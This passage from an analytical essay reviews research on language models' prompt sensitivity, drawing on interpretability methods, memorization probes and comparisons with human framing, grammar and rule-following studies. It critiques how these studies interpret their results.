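Only the first model fails both the second and third questions, which have no label or transparent plastic in common and share hardly any words. It also passes the first question, which tests physical reasoning but not reasoning about belief, and the fourth, which states what Sam recognizes, so the model has nothing to infer. This pattern would justify saying that the model has a conceptual gap if it held across many unpublished stories, several phrasings and repeated runs. Failing a question here means answering it wrong more often than the controls, because a model may get some items right by guessing or from memory.

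GPT-4 in its 2023 versions fits the first column better than the other two, as far as anyone tested it. It failed when the cat was in plain view and the story had no label or plastic, explaining transparency did not help, and it recovered when the story said what the character recognized. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody in these experiments let it reason through the altered stories. Shapira and colleagues asked it to pick an option, and Pi and colleagues cut it off at 30 tokens. A few steps of reasoning remove many errors in arithmetic. If the model had been able to write out its reasoning here, it might also have made the missing step from seeing to believing, and the failure would then have been one of performance.

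## What happens inside the model when the wording changes?

GPT-4's errors about the transparent bag could come from a missing inference or from having no room to work out the answer. Further questions can make one explanation more likely but can't settle it, because two different processes can give the same answers to any finite list of questions. For example, one program might calculate 12 − 5 + 3 while another looks up "10" in a table, and with a large enough table the two would get the same score. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* therefore argues that serious research on what models can do has to look at their internal mechanisms as well as their answers.

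A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. The weights stay the same across prompts, but the activations depend on the prompt. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if the activations changed slightly. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a text is a famous speech. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

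Researchers intervene on a model's activations to find out what it uses. In ablation, they switch some activations off. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might save the activations for "The capital of France is" and then run the model on "The capital of Germany is". If copying one component's saved activations into the second run changes the answer from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component helps determine the answer.

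### How far a new wording can move an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function that turns a hidden state into the log probability of the correct answer. Two wordings of a question produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line over short distances, gives

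change in log probability ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

size of the change ≤ size of the gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

as long as the straight-line approximation holds. Here is an invented example with only two activations. The gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has a size of 0.5, and the correct answer has a probability of 40% under the first wording.

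| Shift in the hidden state | Distance | Bound on the change | Estimated change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 66% |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 24% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |

The same bound limits how far each of the three shifts can move the answer, but the third has no effect because it is at right angles to the gradient. The actual movement can therefore be smaller than the bound.

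Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the bound rose. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, most layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they push equivalent prompts apart.

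I would accept the algebra more readily than this conclusion.

The image comparison scales every list of activations to length 1, while the formula for language models uses the raw distance. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, so the distance between them can grow even if they point in much the same direction. A rise in the bound with depth also can't explain sensitivity, because the difference in log probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer it is calculated from, and the lowest bound is the tightest limit on it. At a distance of 70, the straight-line approximation also may not hold.

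Liu and Chu also ran a patching experiment. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings of an ARC-Challenge question, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the hidden state from one wording to the other a quarter of the way through the layers cut this difference to 1.66. Copying halfway through cut it to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

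They describe this as evidence that the distance causes the sensitivity. However, copying the complete hidden state of every token would have removed the difference entirely, because all later layers would then have received identical input. Some difference remained, so they presumably copied only part of the hidden states, such as the last token's. When the copy is made later, the other tokens have fewer layers in which to make the answers differ again, so almost any model would show this pattern. The experiment doesn't explain why the two wordings produced different states.

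They measured how much of the variation in a model's logits (its raw scores for tokens, before conversion to probabilities) came from the template and how much came from the question. In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation. But a template can move the logits without changing the answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter likely to come next, while others stop after the last option. Suppose options A and B score 3 and 5 with one template and −7 and −5 with another. Changing the template lowers both scores by 10, but B still wins by 2.

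Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. This order has little to do with meaning. Liu and Chu suggest that typing errors most disrupt how the software splits words into tokens. They also write in the main text that shifting tokens out of position moves the hidden state more than swapping in synonyms, but in the appendix they report the reverse for every model.

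### Words that act together

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer down by the words that produced it. An interaction is the extra effect that a group of words has when all of them are present. The researchers calculate it by masking words in the question and recording the log odds of the correct answer each time. In this invented example, the question is which animal does NOT lay eggs, and the correct answer is "dogs".

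| Words left visible | Score for "dogs" |
|---|---|
| Neither "NOT" nor "eggs" | 0 |
| Only "NOT" | 0.2 |
| Only "eggs" | −1.0 |
| Both | 1.5 |

The interaction between the two words is 1.5 − 0.2 − (−1.0) + 0 = 2.3. Larger groups follow the same rule, with alternating plus and minus signs. But each extra word doubles the number of masked versions, so ten words need 1,024.

Qin and colleagues report a real case with a similar question. When "Answers" in the template became "ANSWERS", the model switched from "dogs" to a wrong option. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, going from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

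Their sensitivity score measures how much strong interactions change between two templates. For each interaction that is strong under at least one template, they divide the change in its effect by the average size of the two effects, then average the results. The score ranges from 0, meaning no change, to 2. They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign. Most strong interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

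Four factors went with lower scores:

- Almost all models with instruction or chat training scored lower than their base versions.
- Larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them. The difference remained when the number of weights in use was similar.
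- Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the score, and in most models the first example helped most.

The same four factors appeared in open-ended tasks with paraphrased instructions. They mainly made interactions between a few words more stable and had little effect on interactions between many words.

The first factor seems to conflict with earlier results. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Gemma-4-12B less stable, and Cox and colleagues found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive to phrasing. Qin and colleagues compared many more pairs of models, but an interaction can change without changing the answer, so the studies may not disagree.

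Despite its name, the method calculates interactions entirely from the model's outputs on masked prompts, without looking inside the model. Qin and colleagues cite a proof that the interactions always add up to the model's output, but this is true of any function, including a lookup table, so it isn't evidence that the model combines words in this way. They also find that the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the output, which is more informative.

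The score also exaggerates some changes. A drop from 0.11 to −0.01 scores 2, the same as a drop from 0.9 to −0.9. Calculating an interaction between ten words also involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, compared with four for an interaction between two words. If a new template shifted every output by a small random amount, the combined error would be 16 times as large for the ten words. Interactions between many words could therefore look fragile in any model, although Qin and colleagues' procedure for limiting the number of strong interactions may reduce this effect.

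### Detecting recitation

Probes work best on the simplest kind of memorization, which is reciting a text word for word. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) collected 100 texts that the small open model Pythia 1B could recite, such as speeches, Bible passages and software licences, and matched each with a similar text it could not recite. A single activation in a middle layer distinguished memorized tokens from the others with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used one such activation to label two million tokens of ordinary training text. Probes trained on those labels reached 99.9% accuracy.

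The 99.9% figure mainly measures agreement with the activation that supplied the labels. The probes were also nearly perfect on memorized and unmemorized texts of the same kind, such as two speeches, which is more convincing. Slonski also changed the memorized speeches or the text in front of them. The table gives the probe's reading in the last layer, from 0 to 100, and the model's loss.

| Prompt | Probe reading | Loss |
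|---|---|---|
| Memorized speech | 98.6 | 0.15 |
| "Here is a random text" in front | 98.6 | 0.15 |
| Five versions reworded with synonyms in front | 47.2 | 0.92 |
| The same, with the speech itself also reworded | 4.2 | 1.26 |

Speeches that the model had not memorized had a loss of 1.7 after the same treatment as in the last row. So the model still predicted the famous speeches better, even though the probe detected almost no memorization. A low reading on a reworded benchmark question therefore wouldn't rule out help from memory. It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from rewording the speech, because the five versions in front had already halved the reading.

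The probe can also give false alarms. Placing five memorized speeches before an unfamiliar one raised the probe's reading from 0 to 25 but hardly changed the model's predictions.

In the intervention, Slonski subtracted activity along the direction that the probe had learned. A search algorithm set how much to subtract at each layer to make memorized texts as hard to predict as unmemorized ones without affecting the latter, and it succeeded. In Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, the model had predicted "nation" with near certainty after "one day live in a". Afterwards, its top predictions were "house" at 22% and "place" at 11%. Activity along this direction evidently matters for recitation. But the search was designed to produce this result, so its success doesn't show that the direction contains only memory. Slonski also says that the method mainly detects verbatim memorization.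 It might miss a stored answer, such as "10" for Maya's problem, that a model gives without reciting any text.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studies recitation using the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. One sample prompt lists numbers that go up in tens and end at 147. The original model continues to 197 and then writes 008, 018, 028, 038. A version labelled KFAC, after a standard method for approximating curvature, also continues to 197 and 008, but then writes 019, 029, 039, so it still counts in tens for a while. Given a piece of website text, the same version writes a fluent alternative to the original wording, while another version just repeats the word "measure". These samples suggest that exact recitation can fail while more general patterns survive, but they are too few to show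 how often that happens or which other abilities suffer.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's hidden states separately over questions that need reasoning, such as "(5+2)*3", and questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needed, and in LLaMA3-8B these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along that direction.

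They then pushed the hidden states further towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the recall side for recall questions. The table shows the four base models' accuracy, in percent, before and after this change.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.0 → 53.1 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
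| Mistral-7B | 35.1 → 36.2 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.5 → 12.3 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

The direction clearly affects the answers, although three of the four gains on GSM8K are under 2 points. In another test, Hong and colleagues took 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along that direction didn't match GPT-4o's rating. After the push, the model answered 21% of them correctly. This result is hard to interpret without a baseline, because every answer started out wrong and any disturbance could only raise the score.

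The bigger problem is that the direction separates kinds of questions, while the dispute is about how a model answers a given question. Maya's problem would count as a reasoning question even if the model had memorized the answer.

When Hong and colleagues pushed models' hidden states away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on the original problems, where a slight push even helped a little. They take this as a sign that the models partly remember GSM8K. They may be right, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers, and any disturbance might lower accuracy more on harder problems. An equally strong push in a random direction would help test this alternative explanation.

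*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined the same kind of direction in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect the difference between maths and trivia. Hong and colleagues respond to this sort of objection by arguing that their direction works across subjects and languages. That makes it less likely that the direction simply tracks particular words, but reasoning questions may still resemble each other in other ways.

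Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the original model's direction and the retrained model's direction averaged 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The retrained model's direction still separated the groups almost perfectly. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not be the right one after further training. Nabi made no interventions and doesn't claim that the direction causes anything.

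Xie and colleagues' Knights and Knaves puzzles would suit such a study better, because the puzzles used in training look just like the new ones. If a direction separated the two groups, a difference in topic couldn't be the reason.

### Between recall and calculation

For word-for-word recitation, memorized text is fairly distinct from unmemorized text, at least in Pythia 1B. The distinction is less clear when a model has to answer questions. In the study by Hong and colleagues, questions were spread along the direction without a gap, and programming tasks fell near the middle.

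Some mechanisms don't fit on either side. One well-studied circuit, a group of connected components that together perform an operation, involves induction heads. These find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat". This copying rule works even for sentences the model has never seen. Slonski's results suggest that copying can replace recall from memory. When five exact copies of a memorized speech preceded it, the reading for memorization fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while a similar probe for repetition rose from 2.5 to 100. The model could predict the same next word with or without the copies, but with them it would take the word from the prompt instead of from memory.

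Arithmetic could work in a similarly mixed way. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced it to particular components or circuits, but such a circuit could combine many partial heuristics instead of following the method taught in school. As an invented example, one part might respond to the size of the numbers in Maya's problem and make answers between 5 and 15 more likely. Another might respond to their last digits, 2, 5 and 3, and make answers that end in 0 more likely. Together they would produce 10. Neither part stores the answer or subtracts, and each would help with many other problems. If a new wording disrupted only the first part, the model might answer 20, which has the right last digit but the wrong size. An observer who saw only that answer could easily mistake the error for a missing concept.

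*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* gives three conditions for showing that a model represents a concept. The activations must carry information about the concept, influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be able to misrepresent the concept. For Maya's problem, one could look for activations that encode who has given something to whom. Reversing them should make the model add the 5 apples instead of subtracting them. On some prompts, they should also encode the giving incorrectly and lead the model to make the matching error. None of the experiments above tests a single concept in this way.

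### Following one flip to its cause

These studies also do not trace a changed answer to its cause. Qin and colleagues list the word combinations whose effects changed when "Answers" became "ANSWERS", but do not identify the parts of the model responsible. Liu and Chu did intervene on activations, but they report changes in probability averaged over many pairs of prompts.

Slonski comes closest with a memorized phrase that contains "tears and blood". The model predicted "blood" with certainty after "and". When Slonski put a full stop after "and", the prediction became 50% "blood" and 50% "sweat". Slonski's explanation is that the model retrieves each memorized word from the token just before it, which was now a full stop. This is supported by another test with a full stop after every ten words, where the model had trouble predicting only the word right after each full stop. But Slonski didn't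 copy the activations from "and" to the full stop to see whether the model would predict "blood" again.

For Maya's problem, a researcher would first repeat both prompts to check that the paraphrase changes the answer. They would then copy activations from the successful run into the failed one, a few at a time, until the answer returned to 10. Copying activations from late in the model proves little, because they may already contain the finished answer. The researcher would need to find the earliest components that affect the answer, then switch them off while the model solves other problems. If the model failed only on Maya's problem, those components probably stored the answer. If it also began to fail on other problems about giving and receiving, they would more likely help it work out such problems.

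## Are people sensitive to the same changes?

Rewording a question can change people's answers, even when the question is about something they plainly understand. We therefore need to know how people react to a rewording before we treat a model's changed answer as a sign that the model lacks a concept the question requires.

### One choice, two descriptions

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people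 would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain option. In the second, only 22% did.

Nobody concludes from this that the students couldn't subtract 400 from 600 or didn't understand what dying means. The two descriptions arguably differ slightly in meaning, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. Still, the 50-point shift is as large as many that researchers have reported for models.

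The order of the answers affects people's choices too. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) cites earlier survey research in which people favoured options near the end of a list (a recency effect) or tended to agree with whatever the question stated (acquiescence).

Models sometimes reproduce a human pattern of this kind. *A moral Turing test* collected answers from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, to a published set of moral dilemmas. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they have to push the person onto the tracks themselves, and the models' answers showed the same pattern. But the models' training data may have included these famous dilemmas, along with people's usual answers. The version with pushing also differs from the impersonal one in more than wording, and many philosophers think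 the difference matters morally.

### Human biases and typing errors

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested the resemblance more systematically with survey questions. They took five biases that survey researchers had found in people, such as the effect of answer order, and wrote pairs of questions designed to reveal each one. One well-known bias is that people are more willing to say the government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. They also made three kinds of change that shouldn't affect people, including typing errors. They tested nine models from 2023, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

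The models generally did not show the human biases, especially if they had been trained on human feedback. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted in response to changes such as typing errors.

The typing errors are an important control because without them, a researcher could easily mistake a model's general instability for a human-like bias. Suppose that moving an option to the end of the list makes a model choose it 10 points more often, as it might with people. This looks like a human recency effect, but if a misspelled word in the question also shifts the answers by 10 points, the first shift may be only another case of the model's instability.

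Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with trends from earlier studies of people. They didn't give their misspelled questions to a new group of people, so their result depends on how well the earlier findings apply to those questions.

### The same instructions for people and models

Li and colleagues at the University of Bamberg gave people and models the same altered instructions for two labelling tasks, rating how offensive a text is and choosing the emotion that fits a text. Five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 70 billion weights, gave 100 answers to each text under each version of the instructions. The people, recruited in the United States through Prolific, gave ten answers per text and version. Each person saw only one version per task, so nobody could notice what had changed.

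Each task had nine altered versions. Li and colleagues measured their effect with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. For five kinds of change, the table gives the divergence between answers to the original instructions and answers to the altered ones. The last column shows whether a separate statistical test found a change in people's answers.

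| Task and change | Five models | People | Significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: a different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
| Offensiveness: typing error in a label | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Offensiveness: labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Offensiveness: a finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |
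| Emotion: a different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.02–0.04 | 0.32 | No |
| Emotion: typing error in a label | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Emotion: labels in capitals | 0.04–0.20 | 0.32 | No |
| Emotion: labels in shuffled order | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 | No |
| Emotion: synonyms as labels | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes |

Across all nine changes and both tasks, the average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human figure is probably chance, so it doesn't show that people are more sensitive than models. If half the population would call a remark offensive, the share in a group of ten has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 answers. Two groups of ten people will therefore often differ even if they read identical instructions. Changing a conjunction like "or" can hardly matter to anyone, yet it produced a distance of over 0.3 in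 people, which gives a rough idea of how large these chance differences are.

A better comparison is how much the distance varies from one change to another. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, and Li and colleagues conclude that people react less to typing errors and label order. I think this is probably right, but the size of the contrast is doubtful. For each task, they chose six of the nine changes by how much each had shifted the models' answers, and deliberately included the most extreme cases. This guarantees a wide range for the models but not for people. The noise in the human answers could also hide small effects.

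The statistical test found some effects of label order and typing errors in people, though each appeared in only one of the two tasks. The label-order result is barely significant, and the test treats the texts as independent even though each person labelled 20 of them. One unusually strict person can shift the answers to all 20, so the test may give too many false positives. The typing error had a clearer effect, which counts against the common assumption that people read past such errors. An error in an answer label may matter more than one elsewhere, because people have to choose among the labels.

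People and models both reacted strongly to new sets of labels. This is the closest match between them in the study, but it isn't surprising. If a new label is added to a scale between "slightly offensive" and "very offensive", some people who had chosen one of those two should now choose the new one. A new set of options changes the question, so different answers are not evidence of brittleness.

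One change, an instruction to be careful with answers, seemed to affect people more than the models. It shifted people's emotion labels slightly, while the models' distances stayed between 0.04 and 0.09.

### Rewording moral dilemmas

It is harder to say what a stable response would be when a dilemma has no agreed answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used scenarios from the Moral Machine, a large study in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In a typical scenario, the car can either kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its three younger passengers. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given language models such scenarios and reported that several of their preferences resembled people's.

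Oh and Demberg found a mistake in how that study had generated its scenarios. For example, in the scenarios about numbers of lives, choosing "Case 1" favoured the larger group about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour saving more lives. They balanced the scenarios and tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 on 50,000 of them, each in 16 formats. The formats differed in the order of the cases, the punctuation, the wording of the instructions, and whether the options were "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

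They also wrote control scenarios in which one option kills people and the other spares them. The table gives the average results in percent. An answer counts as changed if it differs from the answer to the original format with "Case" labels.

| Model | Changed answers, "Case" labels | Changed answers, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer in all 16 formats | Correct on controls, "Case" labels | Correct on controls, "(A)/(B)" labels |
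|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 | 57.8 | 0 | 89.5 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 41.3 | 0.01 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1 | 41.6 | 1.3 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4 | 25.4 | 12.6 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models can follow the instructions but cannot reason about moral dilemmas. With "(A)" and "(B)" labels, however, Llama 2 7B scored barely above guessing on scenarios with an obvious answer, so it is doubtful that it could even follow the instructions.

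The 12.6% for the largest model sounds worse than it is. If each of the 15 other formats had an independent 10% chance of changing an answer, only about 21% of the answers would stay the same across all of them. Oh and Demberg also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some would probably have changed even with an identical prompt. One of their edits also changes the meaning by asking which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which could reasonably affect a choice between passengers and pedestrians.

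A model may also change its answer because it has no preference. Oh and Demberg looked at about 1,000 scenarios for each of six differences between the two groups, such as their age or number. They compared the answers to three prompts at a time and counted a disagreement unless all three matched. Random answers would disagree in 75% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B's answers disagreed in 70% of the scenarios about gender, but in only 22% of those about the number of lives and 16% of those about people versus pets. The model seems to prefer saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, and to be close to indifferent between men and women. A person with those values might also pick between a man and a woman almost at random.

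We don't know how people would have answered across the 16 formats, because none were asked. Oh and Demberg assume that small changes would hardly affect people because their values are more deeply held. That may be true of swapping "Case 1" for "(A)", but the disease problem shows that people can reverse a choice about life and death when the same options are described differently.

### Can a model tell whether a sentence is grammatical?

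A dispute about grammar shows how much the form of a question can matter when researchers compare models with people. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They tested two GPT-3 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, in November 2022 and January 2023, and ChatGPT in February 2023. Each model judged each sentence ten times, giving 2,400 answers. For comparison, 80 native speakers each judged ten of the sentences, also ten times.

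The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered "yes" 75% of the time. Davinci-003 did so 89% of the time, accepting nearly all the grammatical sentences but also most of the ungrammatical ones. When a model judged the same sentence again, it changed its answer about 22% of the time. People were more accurate and more consistent on the ungrammatical sentences, while the differences on the grammatical ones were not significant. Dentella and colleagues conclude that models of this kind shouldn't serve as theories of human language.

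The instability isn't prompt sensitivity, because the prompt stayed the same. Dentella and colleagues argue that models should be at least as stable as people because models don't get tired or distracted. But the models ran on their default settings, which normally involve random sampling. People could also remember what they had said about the same sentence a few minutes earlier, which a model can't do if it receives each prompt separately.

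Sampling doesn't explain the bias towards "yes", though. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose to 85%.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied with two new tests. For the first, they paired each sentence with another that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, so that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. They then checked which one the model gave the higher probability. The model isn't asked about grammar, so a habit of answering "yes" can't affect the result. The models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence almost every time, except with centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. In "The apple that the boy who Maya had met was rotten", for example, a verb such as "picked" is missing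 after "met". People also did badly on these sentences, judging only 47.1% of them correctly.

The more improbable a model rated a sentence compared with its partner, the less often people accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci-002 and −0.67 for davinci-003.

In the second test, Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had seen, which were to answer C for correct or N for incorrect. The models had previously been free to reply as they liked. With the new instructions, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, at least according to Dentella and colleagues' answer key.

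That last result only partly helps the reply, because Hu and colleagues dispute the same answer key. The key marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. It also counts singular "themselves" as an error, though many English speakers use it. If the key is partly wrong, a model that matches it more closely than people do isn't necessarily closer to human grammar.

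The test with pairs is convincing evidence that the models had learned the grammatical differences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of this research, also concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification. But the people judged each sentence alone, which is harder than choosing between two nearly identical sentences. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length, topic and choice of words, so a long grammatical sentence about a rare subject can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about a common subject. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within pairs, the differences in probability tracked people's judgments, but probability did a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't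 paired.

So a model may assign higher probabilities to good sentences than to bad ones and still be unable to say which are good when asked. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) makes the same comparison, between the probability of each sentence and the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether it is a good sentence of English. For davinci-003, the explicit question was an auxiliary factor that hid what the model had learned. The failure still matters to anyone who wants a model to check their grammar, because they need it to answer the question.

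### A rule that stops being true

People also fail to change their behaviour when they should. Psychologists who study learning from rewards have often found that people who are given a rule for a task tend to keep following it when the rewards change, while people who learn the task by trial and error adjust.

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, looked for this effect in four models available at the start of 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each round, the model chose to play Rock, Paper, Scissors against either Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker player, say Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. For the next 40, the two players swapped roles. The researchers ran the task with extended reasoning on and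 off, and with and without a hint such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was true only for the first 40 rounds.

With the hint, all four models were slow to adjust after the swap. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adjusted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more flexible. Extended reasoning helped only somewhat, and its effect differed between models.

The models had plenty of evidence that something had changed. If the swap raised the chance of losing when playing Sam from 15% to 70%, three losses in a row would be about 100 times as likely after the swap as before it (0.70³ ÷ 0.15³). A model might reasonably trust the hint for a few rounds and attribute the first losses to bad luck, but not for 40 rounds.

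This behaviour resembles a memorized response in that the model keeps its answer when the right answer changes. But the answer comes from a sentence in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have seen the game in training. The resemblance to people is also only qualitative. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt suggest that this kind of insensitivity isn't uniquely human, and the results support that, but a model and a person could keep following a rule for different reasons. For example, a person may want to please the experimenter, while a model may have learned in training to give great weight to anything the user states.

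### Which changes affect whom

Few studies have tested both people and models on the same change, so the comparison has several gaps. "Not tested" in the table means that none of the studies described here tested it.

| Change | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcomes described as lives saved or as deaths | Large effect (72% against 22% chose the certain option) | Not tested |
| A new set of answer labels | Clear effect, partly because the options are different | Clear effect, for the same reason |
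| Labels in a different order | Weak effect in one of two tasks | Moderate to large effect in most models |
| Typing error in a label | Effect in one of two tasks | Small to large effect, depending on the model |
| Labels in capitals | No detectable effect | Small to large effect, depending on the model and task |
| A request to be careful | Weak effect in one of two tasks | Little effect |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" replaced by "(A)" and "(B)" | Not tested | 20 to 53% of answers to moral dilemmas changed |
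| The same grammar question asked again | Fairly stable, though people could remember their earlier answers | About 22% of answers differed from the previous one (models from 2022 and 2023) |
| A request to answer the grammar question with C or N | Not tested, since everyone received it | Removed the bias towards "yes" in davinci-003 |
| A hint that stops being true | Often slow to adjust, according to earlier research | Slow to adjust, with large differences between models |

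## What must be mapped before complex cognition can be inferred?

People and models react differently to capital letters, typing errors and answer labels, so a test that works well on people may not work on a model. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This includes content validity, which is whether the tasks cover every important part of the ability, and predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts future performance.

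A test that passes these checks with children can still be a poor test of a model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that inferring an ability from a score depends on background assumptions about how the test-taker reaches its answers. When a child passes the Sally-Anne test, we have other reasons to believe that children develop theory of mind. It appears early, applies specifically to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. A model could reach the same answer by interpolating between the many false-belief stories in its training data, so its success is weaker evidence.

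Ullman uses this point against Kosinski's dilemma that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. He argues that we can trust the tests for children and still doubt them for models. It's rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a motion detector that plays a recording of the same words. His argument seems right, but it can't justify dismissing every future success. Someone who doubts the tests should be able to say what other evidence would change their mind.

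### One failure against a hundred successes

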